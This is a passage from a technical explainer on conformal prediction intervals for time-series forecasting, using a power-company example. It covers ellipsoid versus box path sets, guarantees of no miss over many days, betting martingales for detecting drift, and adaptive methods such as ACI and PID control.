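The guarantee doesn't limit which interval misses or by how much. The one permitted miss could come at the evening peak on the coldest day of the year, and the shortage the battery has to cover could be any size.

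### Ellipsoids

A score can also combine all the errors in a path instead of using only the largest. He and Yang square the error at each step, divide the square by the recent average of squared errors at that step, and average the results over the horizon. The paths whose score is at most q form an ellipsoid (an ellipse when there are two steps) around the forecast. The method needs no separate dataset to estimate typical error sizes, because it scales each path using the errors just before it, by the same rule for old and new paths.

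The method is the multi-step version of TRACK, called TRACK-J, and it also gives more weight to past scores from similar conditions when it sets q. He and Yang compared it with Bonferroni boxes, meaning the sets of paths that stay inside every interval. They measured size by the root volume, which is the volume of the set raised to the power 1/H. For a box, this is the geometric mean of the interval widths. They ran three simulations with independent noise at a horizon of ten steps:

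| Noise | Ellipsoid coverage | Box coverage | Ellipsoid mean root volume | Box mean root volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same size everywhere | 89.9% | 90.2% | 5.58 | 6.09 |
| Size depends on the inputs | 89.9% | 90.4% | 8.06 | 9.86 |
| Size depends on the inputs, skewed | 90.1% | 90.6% | 11.7 | 14.6 |

The ellipsoids were 8% to 20% smaller than the boxes, though only 1% to 5% smaller at three steps. The boxes had almost exactly 90% joint coverage, so the union bound wasted very little here and can't explain much of the reduction. Local weighting can't explain much of it either. The inputs in these simulations were independent over time, so the known inputs help predict the noise at the first step but not at the other nine. Most of the reduction must come from the ellipsoids' shape.

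A box includes paths that almost never occur, such as one with an error of 2.5 standard deviations at each of ten steps. An ellipsoid excludes these paths, which lie near the corners of the box. For ten independent Gaussian errors with known standard deviations, the tenth root of the volume is 4.39 for the 90% ball and 5.15 for the Bonferroni box.

In a fourth simulation, where the size of the noise drifted over time, the ellipsoids were much larger than the boxes on average. At three steps, their mean root volume was 113, compared with 39 for the boxes. The median was 31.6 for the ellipsoids and 38.7 for the boxes, so the typical ellipsoid was smaller than the typical box, but a few were very large. When a path's inputs resembled few past cases, one extreme score could determine q. For a user who needs a usable set every day, the mean matters at least as much as the median.

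On hourly output from the Texas wind farm, with ten steps, the boxes had 97.8% joint coverage and a mean root volume of 235, while the ellipsoids had 90.4% and 205. The boxes had slack here, and a box calibrated on the largest scaled error would probably have removed part of it. Because He and Yang compared the ellipsoids only with Bonferroni boxes, their results don't separate the effect of the shape from the effect of the union bound. On the bike rentals, the two sizes were nearly equal, at 3.93 and 3.99.

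### How far an ellipsoid reaches at one step

A region with a smaller volume can still give wider intervals at individual steps. For ten independent Gaussian errors, the 90% ball has a radius of 4.0 standard deviations, so it contains paths that are 4.0 standard deviations off at one step and exactly right at the other nine. The Bonferroni box allows an error of at most 2.58 standard deviations at any step. When the company asks how high demand could be at 6 p.m., the ball gives a margin 55% wider than the box.

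The company could derive an interval for each hour from the ball, but the ten intervals, each ±4.0 standard deviations, would have 99.9% joint coverage and so be wider than necessary. English and colleagues give this loss of precision as a reason to prefer boxes when users reason about single time steps. Sun and Yu's experiments also support this preference. When they used the length of the whole error vector as the score for 25-step particle forecasts, without scaling the steps, the average area per step was 7.21, compared with 1.08 for the copula method.

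Correlated errors make the comparison worse for the ellipsoid. He and Yang's score sums squared errors and ignores the correlation between steps, so the ellipsoid doesn't tilt toward likely paths. With ten Gaussian errors and a correlation of 0.9 between every pair, the ellipsoid reaches about 5.0 standard deviations at each step and has a root volume of about 5.5. The box from the largest scaled error reaches 2.08 standard deviations and has a root volume of 4.2.

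The ellipsoid bounds totals more tightly than the Bonferroni box. If the company buys fuel for the whole period, it cares about the sum of the ten errors. With independent errors, the sum can reach 12.6 standard deviations within the ball and 25.8 within the box. However, a company that knows in advance that only the total matters can use the error of the total as its score, which gives a 90% interval of ±5.2 standard deviations.

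### Many comparable paths, or assumptions about one series

Using the largest scaled error as the score gives an exact guarantee only if the calibration paths and the new one are exchangeable. The hospital's records of past patients can meet this condition. The power company now needs only nine past days instead of 239 for an hourly forecast of a day, and nine separate years instead of 119 for a monthly forecast of a year. But these days or years still come from a single record, and demand nine years ago may be of little use for predicting next year's.

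A table in *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* shows the same division among earlier methods. Methods with a guarantee of exactly 1 − α for whole paths assume exchangeable series, while methods for a single series have approximate or long-run guarantees.

English and colleagues adapt their score to a single series by cutting the calibration stretch into blocks and moving them one at a time from the front to the end. Each rotation gives one more score. Coverage approaches the target as the training data and the number of rotations grow, provided that the rotated scores have nearly the same distribution as the true score and the forecaster's errors are close to those of an ideal forecaster. For forecasts of US economic output over four quarters, coverage was 79% against an 80% target, measured on only 100 overlapping stretches of the record.

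He and Yang assume a stationary series whose dependence fades quickly enough. Part of their bound on the coverage error grows with √(D/n), where n is the number of past scores. D is roughly the length of the training window, plus the length of the window that sets the scales, plus twice the horizon. In their simulations, with a training window of 100 and a horizon of ten steps, this term exceeds 0.15 before it is multiplied by an unspecified constant. The measured coverage was far closer to the target than the bound can guarantee.

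A single score also doesn't protect against drift. It has only one coverage gap instead of one per step, but the gap for the whole path can be much larger than the gap for a single step. In the earlier example, where the ten errors are independent and the forecasts start to run 50 MW low, intervals from the largest scaled error miss at least one value 19% of the time instead of 10%, about as often as the Bonferroni intervals.

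## Forecasting again and again: the chance of ever being wrong

A company that forecasts a whole path at once can compare it with past paths. But most evenings the power company makes a single forecast, learns the outcome the next day and forecasts again. Even if the errors are exchangeable, so that drift and dependence don't affect the 90% coverage of each interval, the chance that at least one interval has missed grows with the number of intervals.

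### Independent misses

Vovk (2002) proved in *On-line Confidence Machines are well-calibrated* that if the company adds each day's error to its record before setting the next margin, the misses are independent, even though it uses every error many times. If the method breaks ties at random, each interval misses with probability exactly α, whatever happened on the other days.

The proof that Angelopoulos and colleagues give rests on ranks:

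1. Whether the interval on day t misses depends only on the rank of that day's score among the first t scores.
2. Suppose we know the first t scores but not the order in which they arrived, and we also know every later score. Exchangeability makes each of the t scores equally likely to be the one from day t, so that day's score is equally likely to have any rank.
3. This knowledge is enough to work out every later miss, because the rank of a later score among all the scores so far doesn't depend on the order of the first t.
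4. The later misses therefore carry no information about a miss on day t. Since this is true for every t, all the misses are independent.

The random tie-breaking also removes the effect of rounding. With 14 past errors, tomorrow's error is equally likely to have any of 15 ranks. The interval misses with probability 1/15, or 6.7%, if the margin is the largest past error, and 13.3% if it is the second largest. A company that tosses a coin each evening to choose between the two misses with probability exactly 10%. Forecasters don't have to toss the coin, though. *Hedging predictions in machine learning* points out that the method without randomisation never makes more errors than the randomised one.

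Over a year of daily forecasts, 90% intervals miss 36.5 times on average, with a standard deviation of 5.7. The share of misses settles at 10% as the run gets longer. In *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, Shafer and Vovk (2007) call this long-run accuracy the method's "most novel and valuable feature", because it holds even though all the predictions rest on one accumulating dataset. But the chance that thirty intervals in a row all contain the true value is only 0.9³⁰, or 4%.

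The long-run share of misses can also stay correct when forecasters learn some outcomes late and others never. Nouretdinov and Vovk (2003) studied this setting in *Criterion of calibration for Transductive Confidence Machine with limited feedback*. Feedback can be rare, but to guarantee the correct share of misses for every possible conformity score, the number of known outcomes has to grow faster than the logarithm of the number of forecasts.

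### One calibration set for every day

The misses are no longer independent if the company sets its margin once and keeps it, because all the intervals then share one threshold.

With the island's 19 errors, a 90% target and i.i.d. days, each interval has a 10% chance of missing before any outcomes are known. After one miss, the chance that the next interval also misses rises to 14.3%, because the first miss makes it more likely that the margin is too small. Over 100 days, the number of misses averages 10, with a standard deviation of 7, compared with 3 if misses were independent. Over a longer run, the share of misses settles at a rate that depends on the calibration set and follows the Beta distribution, and forecasting more days with the same margin doesn't move that rate toward 10%.

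Because the misses cluster, thirty intervals from the island's fixed margin all hold with probability 14.5%, compared with 4.2% for independent intervals. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for i.i.d. data and m intervals, this probability is always at least (1 − α)ᵐ and approaches that bound as the calibration set grows. With 999 calibration errors, it falls to 4.4%.

They conclude that with a large calibration set, a forecaster can't do much better than the union bound, which is nearly exact when misses are independent.

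### No miss for T days

Suppose the company wants a 90% chance of no miss at all over the next T days. The largest margin that its record supplies is the largest of the n past errors, so it uses that margin on every one of the T days. If no two errors are equal, the chance of success follows from exchangeability alone:

1. At least one interval misses exactly when the largest of all n + T errors, old and new, is a new one.
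2. Each of the n + T errors is equally likely to be the largest.
3. The largest is therefore an old one, and every interval holds, with probability n/(n + T).

This probability is at least 1 − α if

T ≤ αn/(1 − α).

With n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, the company can forecast for 111 days while keeping the probability of at least one miss below 0.1. The union bound adds up the daily miss probability of 1/1,001, so it allows 100 days. It is almost exact because runs with several misses are rare. Over 111 days, the average number of misses is 0.111, and the probability of at least one is 0.0999.

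The table shows how many past errors the company needs:

| Days without a miss | 90% probability, exact | 90%, union bound | 99% probability, exact | 99%, union bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 270 | 299 | 2,970 | 2,999 |
| 365 | 3,285 | 3,649 | 36,135 | 36,499 |

The company needs nine years of records for a 90% chance of a year without a miss, and 99 years for a 99% chance. The island's 19 errors are enough for a 90% chance of two days without a miss.

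Giving each whole path a single score leads to the same answer. If the company cuts 999 past errors into nine blocks of 111 days and scores each block by its largest error, the 90% margin is the largest of the nine scores, which is also the largest of the 999 errors. This margin holds for all of the next 111 days with probability 9/10.

So nearly all of the extra width comes from requiring no misses. If the mainland errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 MW, the largest of 1,000 errors is typically about 340 MW, roughly twice the 165 MW margin for a single 90% interval. Using the second-largest error as the margin would make the intervals slightly narrower, but the guarantee would hold for only 54 days. A margin of twice the largest error would usually go much longer without a miss, but the company couldn't prove this from exchangeability alone.

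### Runs without an end

The company could raise its margin whenever a new error breaks the record. This doesn't change the chance of getting through T days without a miss, because the first miss is the first new record either way. On day t of the run, the new error breaks the record with probability 1/(n + t), and multiplying the chances of no record gives

1000/1001 × 1001/1002 × … = n/(n + T),

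as before. Updating does make later misses rarer. Over ten years, starting from 1,000 errors, the company expects 1.5 misses if it updates the margin and 3.6 if it doesn't. The chance of at least one miss is 78% in both cases.

If the company forecasts forever, its misses never stop. New records on different days are independent, and their probabilities 1/(n + 1), 1/(n + 2), 1/(n + 3) and so on have an infinite sum. By the second Borel–Cantelli lemma, new records therefore happen infinitely often with probability 1. Any finite margin taken from past errors is at most the largest of them, so every new record is a miss. If the company uses the largest past error, misses do become very rare, with only about 2.3 more expected each time the number of past errors grows tenfold.

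A forecaster might instead try to spread α over infinitely many days by giving later days smaller and smaller allowances. For example, the allowances

α/(1 × 2), α/(2 × 3), α/(3 × 4), …

add up to exactly α, so the union bound guarantees that the chance of ever missing is at most α. But the interval on day t is finite only if that day's allowance is at least 1/(n + t). With 1,000 past errors and α = 0.1, the allowance falls below this level on the tenth day, when the interval becomes infinite.

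No other division of α keeps every interval finite. Day t needs an allowance of at least 1/(n + t), and these minimums have an infinite sum, so any allowances with a finite sum must eventually fall below them. The company can keep the intervals finite for longest by giving each day exactly the minimum, which uses up the 10% after 105 days.

The company can get finite intervals forever if it assumes a shape for the tail of its error distribution. If it knows that its errors follow a bell curve, the allowances above give a margin of 6.1 standard deviations on day 10,000, or about 610 MW on the mainland. But the guarantee then depends on the assumed probability of errors far larger than any the company has seen.

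### Coverage at a time the forecaster chooses

Forecasters who can accept a steady 10% miss rate may still want a margin that is reliable whenever they use it. Ordinary conformal prediction guarantees this only if they fix the size of the calibration set in advance. If they keep collecting forecast errors until the interval is narrow enough to be useful, they tend to stop when the margin happens to be too small.

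Scharfstein and Kuchibhotla (2026), in *Time-uniform conformal and PAC prediction*, require 90% coverage for a new case at any stopping time, even one that depends on the data. They show that this is the same as requiring the margin's lowest coverage over time to average at least 90%. In 100 simulated streams of 100,000 observations each, the lowest coverage averaged 83.8% for split conformal prediction and 89.0% for their method, which uses a slightly larger past score as the margin at each time.

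One of their versions uses a union bound over time, and its intervals can stay finite in an endless run because the guarantee concerns the margin, whose coverage settles down as data accumulate. The chance that this coverage is far below the target shrinks quickly, so the allowances the union bound needs can have a finite sum. Outcomes never settle down, because each day brings a new chance of an error larger than any before.

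*Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives a related guarantee. With high probability, the miss rate stays below α for every calibration set size at once, and approaches α as the set grows. The guarantee fails if the safety correction shrinks faster than a certain rate.

Scharfstein and Kuchibhotla assume i.i.d. data. Fang (2026) proves in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* that if the distribution can change in any way, no method with finite intervals can keep the miss probability below α on every day. A sudden change can move the next outcome far outside any such interval. Fang therefore controls the average miss probability over time.

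### Betting against exchangeability

All the guarantees for exchangeable data fail if the data stop being exchangeable, so the company needs a way to notice. It could test every day whether the latest error is unusually large, but a daily test with a 1% false alarm rate has a 97% chance of raising at least one false alarm within a year. Dividing the 1% among the days would make each day's test stricter.

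A conformal test martingale avoids this by combining the evidence in a single number. Each day's error gets a p-value, the share of all errors so far that are at least as large, with ties broken at random. If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, for the same reason that the misses are independent. An imaginary gambler starts with capital of 1 and bets every day that the next p-value will not be uniform.

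A bet is a function f that multiplies the capital by f(p) when the p-value is p. The bet is fair if f averages 1 over all values from 0 to 1. One fair bet that Angelopoulos and colleagues use as an illustration is

f(p) = (1 − p/2)/0.75.

The bet multiplies the gambler's capital by 1.3 if the p-value is 0.05, leaves it unchanged if the p-value is 0.5, and multiplies it by 0.7 if the p-value is 0.95. The gambler can change the bet each day, as long as it depends only on earlier p-values. Because every bet is fair, the expected capital tomorrow equals the capital today, so the capital is a martingale.

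The gambler wins a lot only if the p-values aren't uniform or aren't independent. Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, makes this precise. If the data are exchangeable and the capital starts at 1, then for any threshold c,

P(the capital ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c.

Suppose the gambler stops betting as soon as the capital reaches c. Since the game is fair, the average capital at any later date is still 1. The capital is at least c in every run that has stopped and never negative in the others, so at most a share 1/c of the runs can have stopped. This holds for every date, however distant. If the alarm sounds when the capital reaches 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, and the company doesn't have to divide that 1% among the days.

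The gambler has to bet on the p-values without using the data behind them. Vovk (2019), in *Testing randomness*, notes that if the gambler can bet on the data directly, the capital can be a martingale under every exchangeable distribution only if it never changes. Nobody knows the distribution of tomorrow's demand, so a bet on it would have to be fair under every possible distribution, which requires it to pay the same for every outcome. The p-values are uniform whatever the distribution of demand, so the gambler can make fair bets on them. *Betting on Moments* (2026) gives the same reason for betting on p-values alone.

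The company also has to add each new error to its record. If it compared every day's error with one fixed calibration set that happened to contain small errors, the p-values would tend to be too small on every later day. The capital could then grow without limit even though nothing had changed.

### How fast the capital grows

Vovk tested the method on 9,298 handwritten digits from US postal data, in their original order. The gambler's capital rose from 1 to 4.71 × 10¹⁸, and Vovk judged from its path that a classifier would have needed retraining after about the 2,400th digit. When he shuffled the digits, the capital ended at 0.0142.

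A second test used 740 records of employee absences at a Brazilian courier company. Here the gambler learned from past p-values where new ones tended to fall, an idea from *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line* (2012). The gambler's final capital was 100.50 with the records in their original order and 0.00841 after shuffling. Other settings gave a final capital of up to 3,447, but Ville's inequality applies only to a betting strategy chosen before seeing the data. Every version detected the change only after the 650th record.

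The small final values on shuffled data are typical, because most runs shrink and the average capital stays at 1 only because a few lucky runs grow very large. With the bet above, the capital typically shrinks by about 2% a day while the data are exchangeable. Suppose the errors then grow so that every p-value is 0.05. A gambler who started on the day of the change would reach a capital of 100 in 18 days. A gambler who had already been betting for 1,000 days before the change would typically need 91 days, because the capital would have to recover first. A bolder bet, 0.5/√p, would take only six days from a fresh start, but it typically loses 18% of the capital on each day before the change.

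One remedy is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which gives the gambler one new unit of capital every day and raises an alarm when the total reaches c. Under exchangeability, the average time to the first false alarm is at least c days. This guarantee is weaker, since false alarms will occur eventually. If the company accepts one false alarm every ten years on average, it can set c to 3,650. With the first bet and p-values of 0.05, the alarm would come within 26 days of the change, no matter how much time had passed beforehand.

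### What an alarm tells the forecaster

An alarm at 100 is strong evidence that the scores are not exchangeable, but it doesn't measure the loss of coverage. In the earlier example of an event with a 51% chance on even days and 49% on odd days, a gambler who bets differently on even and odd days would eventually reach any threshold, although the coverage loss is at most 4 percentage points. A strategy that learns from past p-values would also raise an alarm if the errors were shrinking, even though the intervals would then cover the outcome more often than they should.

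The alarm also comes only after intervals have already missed. If every p-value is 0.05, every 90% interval misses, so the company would have had 18 misses in a row before the quickest alarm with the first bet. After an alarm, the company still has to recalibrate, and it needs at least nine forecast errors from the new conditions to get a finite 90% interval.

A low capital doesn't show that the data are exchangeable, either. The gambler may have bet on the wrong kind of change. The first bet, for example, wins only when p-values are small, so it loses capital if the errors shrink. No bet can detect a change that hasn't begun yet, such as the opening of the mine.

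Overlapping forecasts can set off alarms when nothing has changed. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies 96-step forecasts, with a new one starting at every step, so two consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 outcomes. Neighbouring forecasts then have nearly equal error scores, which are not exchangeable. The simulations used an alarm threshold of 20, which should limit false alarms to at most 5% of runs on average. When each forecast had fresh outcomes, 2 or 3 of 60 runs raised an alarm. When the forecasts shared outcomes, 58 or 59 did.

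The guarantee holds again if we use only forecasts that start 96 steps apart and keep the rule for scoring errors fixed. But this leaves far fewer p-values. A company that forecasts monthly sales a year ahead would get one p-value a year.

Spacing the forecasts isn't enough to guarantee the false alarm rate if the forecaster keeps learning from its errors. Learning can also hide a real change. In the experiments by Han and colleagues, a model that corrected its forecasts as outcomes arrived adapted to a lasting change within 96 steps, so its errors looked normal again. A detector using the uncorrected model's errors raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs, while the same detector using the corrected model's errors raised none.

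## Intervals that adjust to their own errors

The company can use adaptive conformal inference (ACI) to recalibrate slightly after every forecast instead of waiting for an alarm. ACI targets long-run average coverage, the fraction of intervals that contain the outcome over many forecasts. It does not guarantee that each interval has a 90% chance of containing the outcome.

### The update rule

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced ACI in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. The target α stays fixed, but the interval on day t uses a working level αₜ. It keeps every outcome whose score is at most the 1 − αₜ quantile of past scores. When the outcome arrives, the working level moves:

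αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it held, and γ is a small step size. A miss lowers the working level, which widens the next interval.

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers the level by 0.0045 and each success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes cancel one miss, so the level stays roughly constant when 90% of the intervals contain the outcome. Ten misses in a row lower the level from 0.1 to 0.055. If the mainland's past errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100 MW, the margin then grows from 165 to 192 MW.

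The working level can fall below 0, where the interval is infinite and cannot miss, or rise above 1, where it is empty and always misses.

### Why the average miss rate approaches the target

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates:

1. The level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. A single step is smaller than γ, and as soon as the level is below 0 or above 1, the next step moves it back.
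2. Over T forecasts, the intermediate levels cancel, which leaves αₜ₊₁ − α₁ = γ(αT − number of misses), with t = T on the left.
3. Dividing by γT shows that the average miss rate differs from α by exactly the difference between the first and last levels, divided by γT.
4. By step 1, the first and last levels differ by at most max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ.

Therefore

|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

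With γ = 0.005 and a starting level of 0.1, the bound is 181/T, or 1.8 percentage points after 10,000 forecasts. The proof uses no probability, so the bound holds for any data, even if an opponent sets each day's demand after seeing the interval.

The level can fall only from 0.1 to −0.005, so the company can have at most 21 more misses than the target allows. The level can rise as far as 1.005, so the company could have up to 181 fewer misses than the target. After 10,000 forecasts, the miss rate therefore lies between 8.2% and 10.2%, but after one year of daily forecasts it could still be as high as 15.8%.

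### A useless forecaster with the same guarantee

A forecaster can reach 90% long-run coverage while ignoring the data, by issuing an infinite interval nine times in ten and an empty one otherwise. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, stress that long-run coverage does not rule out such solutions or ensure reliable coverage at any single time.

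ACI can end up close to this pattern. Suppose a mine opens, every error now exceeds all the errors in the company's record, and the company doesn't add new errors to that record. With γ = 0.005, the first 23 intervals miss, which pushes the level below zero and makes the next intervals infinite. After seven infinite intervals the level is back at zero, so the next interval is finite and misses. From then on, each miss is followed by nine infinite intervals. After 1,000 days the miss rate is 12%, within the bound, although no finite interval has contained the outcome since the mine opened. Adding the new errors to the record would fix this, but the guarantee doesn't require it.

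The guarantee also allows long clusters of misses. If errors shrink and 400 intervals in a row contain the outcome, the level rises to 0.3. A sudden cold spell could then cause 67 misses in a row before the interval becomes infinite. The miss rate over the 467 days would be 14%, but all the misses would fall during the cold spell, when the company most needed its reserve.

Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, discuss a related criticism that they credit to Bastani and colleagues. The working level may oscillate around the right value without settling near it, so that overly wide and overly narrow intervals cancel out in the average.

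### What a steady average costs when nothing changes

If the data are exchangeable, the misses of ordinary conformal prediction are independent, and their total over 10,000 forecasts has a standard deviation of 30. ACI's total never exceeds its target by more than 21 misses, so it is steadier than the total for ordinary conformal prediction. ACI does this by shifting coverage on individual days away from 90%.

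If the data are i.i.d. and the past scores give exact quantiles, the probability of a miss equals the working level, which varies around 10% with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points for γ = 0.005 and 4.7 points for γ = 0.05. This variation does not shrink over time. With split conformal prediction, the standard deviation of the miss probability is 0.9 points for 1,000 past errors and 0.3 points for 10,000.

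Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, ask how much of this is unavoidable. They require the average miss rate over T days to stay within a constant times 1/T^β of α on every possible data sequence, so a larger β is stricter. ACI with a fixed step satisfies this with β = 1. They then measure how far each day's coverage, given the past, is from the target when the data are i.i.d., and add up these deviations over the T days.

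For β up to 1/2, a method can satisfy the requirement and still match split conformal prediction, whose total deviation grows like √T. One such method runs split conformal prediction and overrides it only when the count of misses is about to leave the permitted range. For β above 1/2, the total deviation must grow at least as fast as T^β. The count of independent misses varies by about √T, so even a forecaster who knows the true distribution must make repeated corrections to stay within a narrower range.

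A common compromise is to shrink ACI's steps over time. With steps proportional to 1/t^(1−β), the total deviation grows like T^((1+β)/2), which is faster than the necessary √T for every β between 0 and 1. At β = 1/2 and T = 10,000, the two rates give 1,000 and 100, ignoring constants.

Liang and colleagues propose another method for independent data whose distribution drifts. It uses split conformal prediction and resets the calibration set when a test detects drift. Its total deviation is the smallest possible up to a logarithmic factor. This result relies on the independence assumption, which excludes most series in which neighbouring errors resemble each other.

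### Choosing the step size

A large γ adjusts quickly to change but makes the intervals unstable, and a very small one behaves like a fixed level. The 2021 paper used 0.005 because it gave fairly stable levels that still followed visible changes. For a model in which the environment switches between hidden states, the paper derived a bound on each day's coverage error that is smallest when

γ = √(2 × average daily change in the ideal level),

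where the ideal level is the one that would give exactly 90% coverage that day. If the ideal level moves by 0.0002 a day, the best γ is 0.02. Forecasters rarely know this rate in advance.

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. It took forecasts from a standard volatility model, refitted to the latest 1,250 trading days, and measured coverage over 500-day windows. The paper shows results for four stocks, chosen because a fixed level clearly failed on them. On these four, ACI's coverage varied no more than it would if misses were independent, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Coverage was stable when the conformity score measured errors relative to the forecast, but with plain absolute errors it swung widely despite the adjustments.

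Gibbs and Candès's 2022 method, DtACI, runs several copies of ACI with different step sizes γ instead of choosing one. After each outcome, every copy gets a penalty based on how far its miscoverage level was from the highest level at which its interval would still have contained the outcome. At a 90% target, the penalty for a level that was too high is nine times the penalty for one that was too low by the same amount. Copies with large penalties lose weight, and the method draws the next working level from the copies at random, in proportion to their weights. It also spreads a small share of the weight evenly across the copies, so that one that did badly in calm times can recover quickly.

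An earlier method, AgACI, also combines several copies but weights all past penalties similarly. Gibbs and Candès explain that it can settle on one good step size when the rate of change is constant, but reacts slowly if a long calm period ends abruptly.

### Good performance over every stretch of time

A method that does well on average over ten years may do badly in one month. Strongly adaptive methods are designed to do nearly as well as a good fixed threshold over every stretch of time, short or long. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) introduced one such method, SAOCP, which starts a new copy of a threshold-adjusting algorithm at every step and runs each copy for a limited time.

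*Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives each copy's lifetime as a fixed multiple g of the largest power of two that divides its starting step. A copy started at step 47 lasts g steps, one started at step 48 lasts 16g, and one started at step 64 lasts 64g. At most g log₂ t copies are active at step t, which is 106 at step 10,000 with g = 8. SAOCP averages their thresholds, with weights that depend on past performance. Recently started copies are unaffected by old conditions, so they can dominate the average after a change.

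Each copy uses SF-OGD, which can also run alone. It raises the threshold after a miss, lowers it after a success, and divides each step by a measure of all past gradients. The gradient of the usual loss is always α or α − 1, whether the errors are in kilowatts or megawatts, so the forecaster must still choose a learning rate that suits the units. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) nevertheless describes the division as protection against scores of unknown size.

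A poor choice can leave coverage far below the target. When He and Yang ran SF-OGD alone at a 90% target, its coverage was between 50% and 62% in their four simulations. On the Texas wind farm, its coverage was 13.7% and its average interval width was 4.2, while other methods with near-target coverage had average widths above 60. The threshold probably hadn't had time to rise to the size of the errors.

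### Feedback control

Engineers keep a room at a set temperature with a controller that responds to the latest error, the accumulated error and the expected change. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, apply the same three corrections to prediction intervals. (PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative.)

The proportional part, called quantile tracking, moves the margin itself, not the level:

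qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η(errₜ − α).

With a step size η of 10 MW and a 90% target, a miss widens the margin by 9 MW and a success narrows it by 1 MW. Cancelling terms as before gives a bound of (b + η)/(ηT) if no score exceeds b in absolute value. With b = 400 MW, this is 41/T. The company doesn't need to know b to run the method. Quantile tracking avoids ACI's infinite intervals, but it can be slow to adjust to much larger errors. After the mine opens, covering a 1,000 MW error would take more than 90 misses in a row.

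In practice, Angelopoulos and colleagues usually set η to a tenth of the largest recent score, so that the steps grow with the errors.

The integral part adjusts the margin according to the running total of misses beyond the target. The adjustment is small while the total is moderate and grows steeply as the total approaches a cap. At the cap, the margin becomes large enough, infinite if necessary, to guarantee that the interval contains the outcome. The total can therefore exceed the cap by at most one, which gives long-run coverage even when the scores have no upper limit. The cap may grow with time, as long as it grows more slowly than T.

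The standard correction uses the tangent function and has a cap proportional to T/ln T, so the guarantee is weak for any realistic run. If the constant that sets the cap is 0.1, the bound on the coverage error is 1.7 percentage points after 10,000 forecasts and still 1.1 points after a million.

The derivative part uses a second model, a scorecaster, to predict the next score from past ones. If the company's errors are always larger in the early evening, the scorecaster can widen the interval before the first evening miss. The coverage guarantee holds for any scorecaster because the integral part corrects its mistakes, but a bad one can make the intervals much wider.

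The scorecaster helped most when the original forecasts had errors that a second model could predict. One test used forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths in California from the ensemble that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used in its communications. During the winter wave of 2020–21, the ensemble's 80% intervals for four weeks ahead missed eight times in ten weeks. The PID intervals missed three times, partly because the scorecaster had learned from errors in all 50 states. A second test used half-hourly electricity demand in New South Wales, forecast by a neural network retrained only once a day. The PID intervals followed the daily pattern of errors closely, while ACI's were sometimes extremely wide. Angelopoulos and colleagues caution that such large gains require an imperfect forecaster.

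A PID controller has several settings, and long-run coverage is little help in choosing between them. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series*, ran 343 settings on the same forecasts. Coverage was between 90.1% and 90.9% for all of them, but the widths differed. A setting fixed in advance gave an average width of 0.360, and the narrowest, chosen with hindsight, gave 0.348. The paper's method averages the controllers' margins, weighting each controller by its recent width and misses. It gave an average width of 0.352, achieving two thirds of the possible reduction, which was fairly small.

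### When the controls make intervals much wider

He and Yang compared several adjusting methods with plain split conformal prediction on one-step forecasts. PI is the PID controller without its scorecaster. The table gives average widths at a 90% target, over 100 runs of each test:

| Data | Split conformal | ACI | PI | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, constant noise | 3.33 | 3.34 | 3.51 | 3.53 |
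| Simulation, noise depends on inputs | 4.58 | 4.65 | 5.05 | 5.08 |
| Simulation, the same with skewed noise | 6.02 | 6.10 | 6.85 | 6.87 |
| Simulation, drifting noise | 6.27 | 6.44 | 65.6 | 95.6 |
| Texas wind farm | 73.7 | 67.7 | 67.7 | 68.2 |
| Bike rentals | 1.43 | 1.42 | 1.52 | 1.51 |

In the simulation with drifting noise, both controllers had average widths more than ten times that of split conformal prediction. He and Yang attribute this to a few runs in which the intervals stayed very wide. Coverage was 90.7% for both controllers, so a user who checked only coverage would not have noticed the wide intervals.

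In the first three simulations, the distribution of the errors didn't change over time, so there was nothing to adapt to. The controllers' intervals were 6% to 14% wider than those of split conformal prediction, which had the same coverage. ACI's were at most 2% wider.

Adaptation helped on the wind data. Split conformal prediction covered 92.3% of outcomes, while ACI covered 90.5% with intervals 8% narrower. Past errors were apparently larger than current ones, and the adjusting methods corrected for this.

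### Outcomes that arrive late

By the time the company can check a week-ahead forecast, it has issued six more, and all of them may miss for the same reason. Xiaoqian Wang and Rob Hyndman analyse this delay in *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting*. They run a separate controller for each horizon and for each end of the interval. After n checked forecasts made h steps ahead, the miss rate at one end differs from its target by at most

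(cap + h) / n,

where the cap is the limit on the running total in the integral part. For quantile tracking with a fixed step, scores below 400 MW, η = 10 MW and a starting margin of zero, the bound is (40 + h)/n. After 1,000 forecasts, this is 4.1 percentage points for one day ahead, 4.7 for seven days and 7.0 for thirty. The bound grows with h, but the real error need not. For an interval with two separately controlled ends, the possible loss of coverage is twice as large.

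The guarantee applies to the average at each horizon, and Wang and Hyndman show that it may be uninformative for a window of fixed length, such as one month.

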